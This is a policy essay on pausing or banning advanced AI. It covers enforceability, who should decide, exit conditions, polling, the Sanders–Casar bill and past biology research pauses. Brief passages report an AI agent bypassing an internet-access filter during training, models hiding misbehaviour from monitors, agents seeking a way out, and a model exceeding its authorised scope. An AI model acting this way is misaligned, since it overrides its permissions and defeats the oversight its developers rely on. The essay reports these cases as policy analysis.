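Opponents sometimes reject a limit because someone would break it. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed because the number of countries with the bomb has grown from five to nine. Four more in over half a century could equally count as success, and three of the four never joined the treaty. The article makes a better point when it credits American protection of allies with doing more than the treaty to stop the spread. A limit on AI might also have to work better than the treaty did. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could be fatal if the technology is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe.

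Supporters make the opposite mistake when they judge their proposal by what would happen if every country obeyed. It is fairer to assume some cheating. If a ten-year pause would in practice last four years, its supporters should ask whether that would be enough time for the safety work they have in mind, and how dangerous the end of the pause would be.

A limit is likely to hold without backfiring if its supporters can say who could still break it and how soon others would notice, and can show that it would make people safer even if some developers cheat.

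## Settle who decides and when the limit ends

Even if a limit would work, someone has to decide what other people may build and when they may start again. Such a decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong. Footballers accept a referee's bad decisions because he doesn't play for either team and both teams knew the rules beforehand.

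### Companies, agencies, legislatures and international bodies

A company can act fastest because it can stop its own training without waiting for a law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and Constantin reports that they want every frontier company to make the same commitment. OpenAI is entitled to limit itself in this way, but it has no authority over its rivals, and its directors have to consider investors as well as the people AI might harm. A joint limit would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back a product, which antitrust law often forbids.

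A national agency can bind every company in the country. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey these orders.

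An agency can hire experts and respond to an incident within days. But the president chooses the head of the department, and a government could threaten to impose limits on a company that had criticised it. This power would be safer if the agency had to publish its reasons and the company could appeal to a court.

Legislators have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can remove them. But they work too slowly to revise a technical threshold every few months. It makes sense for them to choose the harm to prevent and the level of risk to accept, and to leave the measurements to an agency.

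Even an elected legislature represents only its own country. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and an American company's mistake could kill them too. An international body would give their governments a say, although many of those governments are unelected and agreement could take years. To combine speed with wider consent, the rules could let a company or agency order a short emergency stop that lapses unless a more representative body confirms it within a fixed time.

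### Polls on limiting superintelligence

Polls have found wide support for limits, but the results depend on the question. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, the 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI combined people who wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe and controllable with people who wanted nobody to develop it ever. The total therefore doesn't show whether Americans prefer a ban that can end or a permanent one.

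In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The poll found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI models smarter than humans. A conditional limit was considerably more popular, with 87% supporting a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup instead asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question usefully included a drawback of rules, but a person who cares only about data security could have chosen them without wanting any limit on capability. People answering these questions did not have to weigh a limit against a lost cure or a Chinese lead.

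Votes can be just as hard to interpret. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 data centre measures were on local ballots in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. They were deciding what to allow near their homes, and many may not object to a more capable model trained elsewhere.

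This evidence justifies legislators in considering a strict limit, and it counts against the claim that only a few activists want one. But it doesn't show where to set a threshold. Pollsters would get more useful evidence by describing a particular limit and what people would lose under it, then asking when the limit should end.

### The charge that companies want to shut out rivals

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and critics repeated the charge when Dario Amodei outlined his proposed law the following year. A columnist at the conservative site Hot Air argues that nearly all the outside evaluators who could do the work belong to a movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic's friends would end up supervising its competitors.

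The column doesn't prove everything it claims about these ties. But a conflict of interest would be a problem whichever company it favoured, and legislators can address it without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They can require evaluators to disclose who funds them, and they can bar anyone with a stake in a company from assessing that company or its rivals.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic wants to improve its models with as little democratic oversight as possible. According to Common Dreams, the draft bill that the company's lobbyists promoted in October would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. That second provision contradicts what Amodei, the company's chief executive, now proposes in his essay, which asks for regulators who can block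 models before the danger is imminent.

A company could want weak rules for itself and heavy ones for everyone else, so one test of a rule is whether it binds whoever proposed it. Amodei's waiting period would bind Anthropic, which is at the frontier. But a rule that binds its proposer can still hurt competitors more. Hot Air puts Anthropic's stock market value at about $1.5 trillion, so the company could bear the cost of complying far more easily than a start-up could.

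It also helps to ask whether the rule would be sound if someone else had proposed it. Hot Air reproduces a critic's claim that Anthropic circulated sample legislation defining a frontier model as one trained on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, around 1% of the compute used to train today's leading models. This would cover many companies far behind Anthropic, which looks like an attempt to burden them. But the European Union chose the same number, and so did Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who have no AI company to protect. In all three cases the threshold is too low to pick out today's frontier, and critics can object to that without proving anything about Anthropic's motives.

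A company's motives still matter when it makes a claim people can't check. If Anthropic reports that a delay made its systems safer, outsiders should ask for the evidence.

Yann LeCun's worry about centralized control would remain even if every company were sincere. TVW reports a similar concern among sceptics, who think talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. If only a few companies could afford a licence, they would have great influence over what everyone else reads and believes. LeCun has started his own AI company, so he has an interest too, and his argument deserves the same test as Amodei's.

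Some limits would centralize AI more than others. A fixed cap makes the leaders stop while smaller companies catch up, which could leave customers with more choice. Smaller companies may give up under a costly licensing system, while the leaders can keep going. A duty to be able to shut a model down would be particularly hard on developers who publish their models for anyone to run, because they can't recall the copies. Supporters of such a duty should say whether they mean to stop developers from publishing models above some level of capability.

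### A date, a finding or no end

A limit can end on a set date, after a finding that the danger has fallen, or only when lawmakers repeal it. If no one acts, the first kind expires and the other two stay in force.

| How the limit ends | If nobody acts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The limit ends | The danger may be as great as before |
| After a specified safety finding | The limit continues | Officials may never be satisfied, or may give in to pressure too soon |
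| Only by repeal | The limit continues | Nobody has to examine whether people still need it |

A fixed end date suits a limit meant to gain time for a known task, such as repairing a security system. If people can measure the danger, the limit can instead end when a finding shows that the danger has passed. Lawmakers can also combine the two by making a limit expire after, say, two years unless an agency publishes evidence that the danger remains. The agency then has to justify extending the limit, and companies can't count on it ending on that date.

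Some exit conditions add very little. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Congress can already end any statute by passing another, so this condition gives it no new power. It also isn't clear which law would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites both Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and a law that helped people who lost those jobs would not address the danger Musk described.

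### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

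The ban on superintelligence has no such end, so Congress would have to pass a new law to lift it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

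The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. A second definition covers AI capable of destroying humanity or taking away its power, including by overthrowing the federal government. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives a broader version of the first definition, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference between matching and exceeding people could decide whether a developer went to prison, and neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

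A regulator could hardly test the second definition by letting a system try to overthrow the government, so it would have to rely heavily on warning signs. The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the ban could cover systems well short of superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra has already hidden misbehaviour from monitors when testers asked it to, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" might cover a model already in use.

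Sanders wants a ban mainly because the harm could be irreversible. He says people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not merely ease off the accelerator. He dismissed the charge of alarmism, telling reporters that being a parent "asleep at the wheel" would be worse, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. Casar objects to letting companies choose how much risk to take with other people's lives, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

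Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, believes the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe and says a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future".

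These are good reasons for a long ban, but not for a permanent one. Scholz's wording allows for lifting it one day. If Uribe is right that superintelligence could go extremely well, people would lose a great deal by still forbidding it once they had learned to build it safely.

Supporters can make a better case for leaving out an exit condition. Congress can repeal the ban at any time, and a written condition would give companies a target to lobby over. A company might also keep preparing if it expects the ban to end in three years, but would put its money elsewhere if it expects the ban to last. Few people consider it a defect that the treaty against chemical weapons has no expiry date.

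The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker than it looks, because many people hope superintelligence will help cure diseases such as cancer, while hardly anyone expects such benefits from nerve gas. A permanent ban makes sense to someone who thinks superintelligence would take power from people however carefully it was built, but someone who thinks today's methods are too dangerous needs a ban only until researchers find safer ones. Congress could accommodate both views by keeping the ban in force but requiring the department to report every two years on whether the reasons for it still hold.

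The exit condition for the temporary pause has its own weakness, because it depends on a process rather than a finding of safety. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving jobs in the department empty, while one who wanted faster development could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. The second possibility is more realistic for now, because President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

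The bill is far from becoming law. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Landes reports that the two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. If it passed, the president could still veto it.

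### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1976

Biologists have twice paused part of their own research and later resumed it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, could escape and spread disease.

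In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to put off the riskiest of these experiments. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called for the moratorium to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to keep the molecules from spreading.

The containment methods came first. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed rooms, filtered air and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. They would still not do the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it paid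 for.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of the 1970s as evidence about the risks came in, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. In one set of tests, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg considered the episode a success. Researchers had done countless experiments by then, and he knew of none that had harmed public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been exaggerated. The safety record alone can't show who was right, since the precautions might have prevented accidents. The mouse experiments are better evidence that the original danger was small, but nobody could have known that in 1974.

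Most of the scientists who met at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and they left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a more democratic approach in 1976. Its council halted the higher-risk DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, questioned experts on both sides. The panel recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Ordinary people were able to judge a technical rule when they had time and access to the experts.

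The case for a similar AI moratorium is weaker in several respects. The biologists were a small community, mostly funded by public grants, and hardly any businesses depended on their work yet. A delay could upset their research plans, whereas an AI moratorium could threaten companies worth over a trillion dollars. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria and test the feared harm on mice. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system that is certain to stop working outside its laboratory, and OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which bacteria don't do.

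### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. The controversial kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn what to look for in nature. In 2011 two research teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this work, but it lasted a year.

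The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It halted new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. Officials feared that an accident, or someone copying the published methods, could start a pandemic.

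The pause would last until the government had reviewed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy, which took just over three years. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department began using a panel to review the most dangerous proposals before funding them. The panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

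The condition did not require anyone to show that the experiments had become safer. This made the condition possible to meet, but it also meant that the result could be only as good as the new policy. The panel reviewed a handful of projects in its first years. The 2014 pause had ended on its stated terms, but the dispute continued. In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that the policy covered too little and recommended expanding it. In May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

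The Sanders–Casar bill's pause on advanced AI would end in much the same way, once officials had written rules. Learning from the virus case, the bill's sponsors could specify what the rules must achieve, for example that monitors catch a stated share of planted sabotage, and require an outside review a few years later.

The government could pause the virus research by withholding its own money, but AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a government needs laws and inspectors to stop them. Officials could also name three groups of viruses, and any laboratory knew whether it worked on one of them. An AI developer may not know that its model has a dangerous capability until training is over. The virus experiments were a small part of biology, while a pause in training would stop the main activity of the companies it covered.

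### Promises under commercial pressure

AI companies have also set limits on themselves, but unlike the NIH, they have competitors to worry about. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

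A serious argument for the change is that if less careful companies carry on, the one that stops may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company may seldom have a lead it considers significant. That would make the promise weakest when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

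Amodei's remaining assurance is that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence that it could build AI safely. This is harder to check than the old pledge, which at least gave outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and use with software tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

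This was a safety finding, but OpenAI would be judging itself. It did not name a test that the safeguards had to pass or an outsider who had to agree. A company losing customers to its rivals has a strong reason to decide quickly that its safeguards are adequate.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Competitors continued their own releases that autumn, including Google with its Gemini 4 models. By the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin reports that they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

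OpenAI's complaint could still be valid even though OpenAI would benefit from rules that slowed Google. The September pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a real loss for safety, but a promise to do so may not last, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. A limit therefore needs a law or an enforceable agreement behind it to survive a close race, and that law or agreement should let someone whose income doesn't depend on the answer decide when to resume.

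### Temporary limits that never end and exits that come too early

Officials may keep asking for one more study because they will be blamed if they lift a limit and something goes wrong, but will rarely hear from patients who might have been cured had they lifted it. It helps to decide in advance which studies they need and, if they still keep the limit, to make them explain publicly why the results were not enough.

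Companies, by contrast, may be tempted to treat the end of a review as proof that a model is safe, when it shows only that the reviewers finished their paperwork. An exit condition should specify what must be true of the model or its safeguards, as well as which meetings must take place.

Majority support is also not enough to make a limit legitimate. A majority could vote to exempt the country's favourite company or to forbid a harmless rival. Elected legislators have the authority to decide, but they still owe reasons to the people who lose.

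Supporters of a limit have settled who decides and when it ends well if they can do three things. They can name an accountable body with no stake in the outcome to apply the limit. They can show that it binds the people who wrote it as firmly as it binds their rivals. They can also say what finding would lift the limit and when someone must next check for it.
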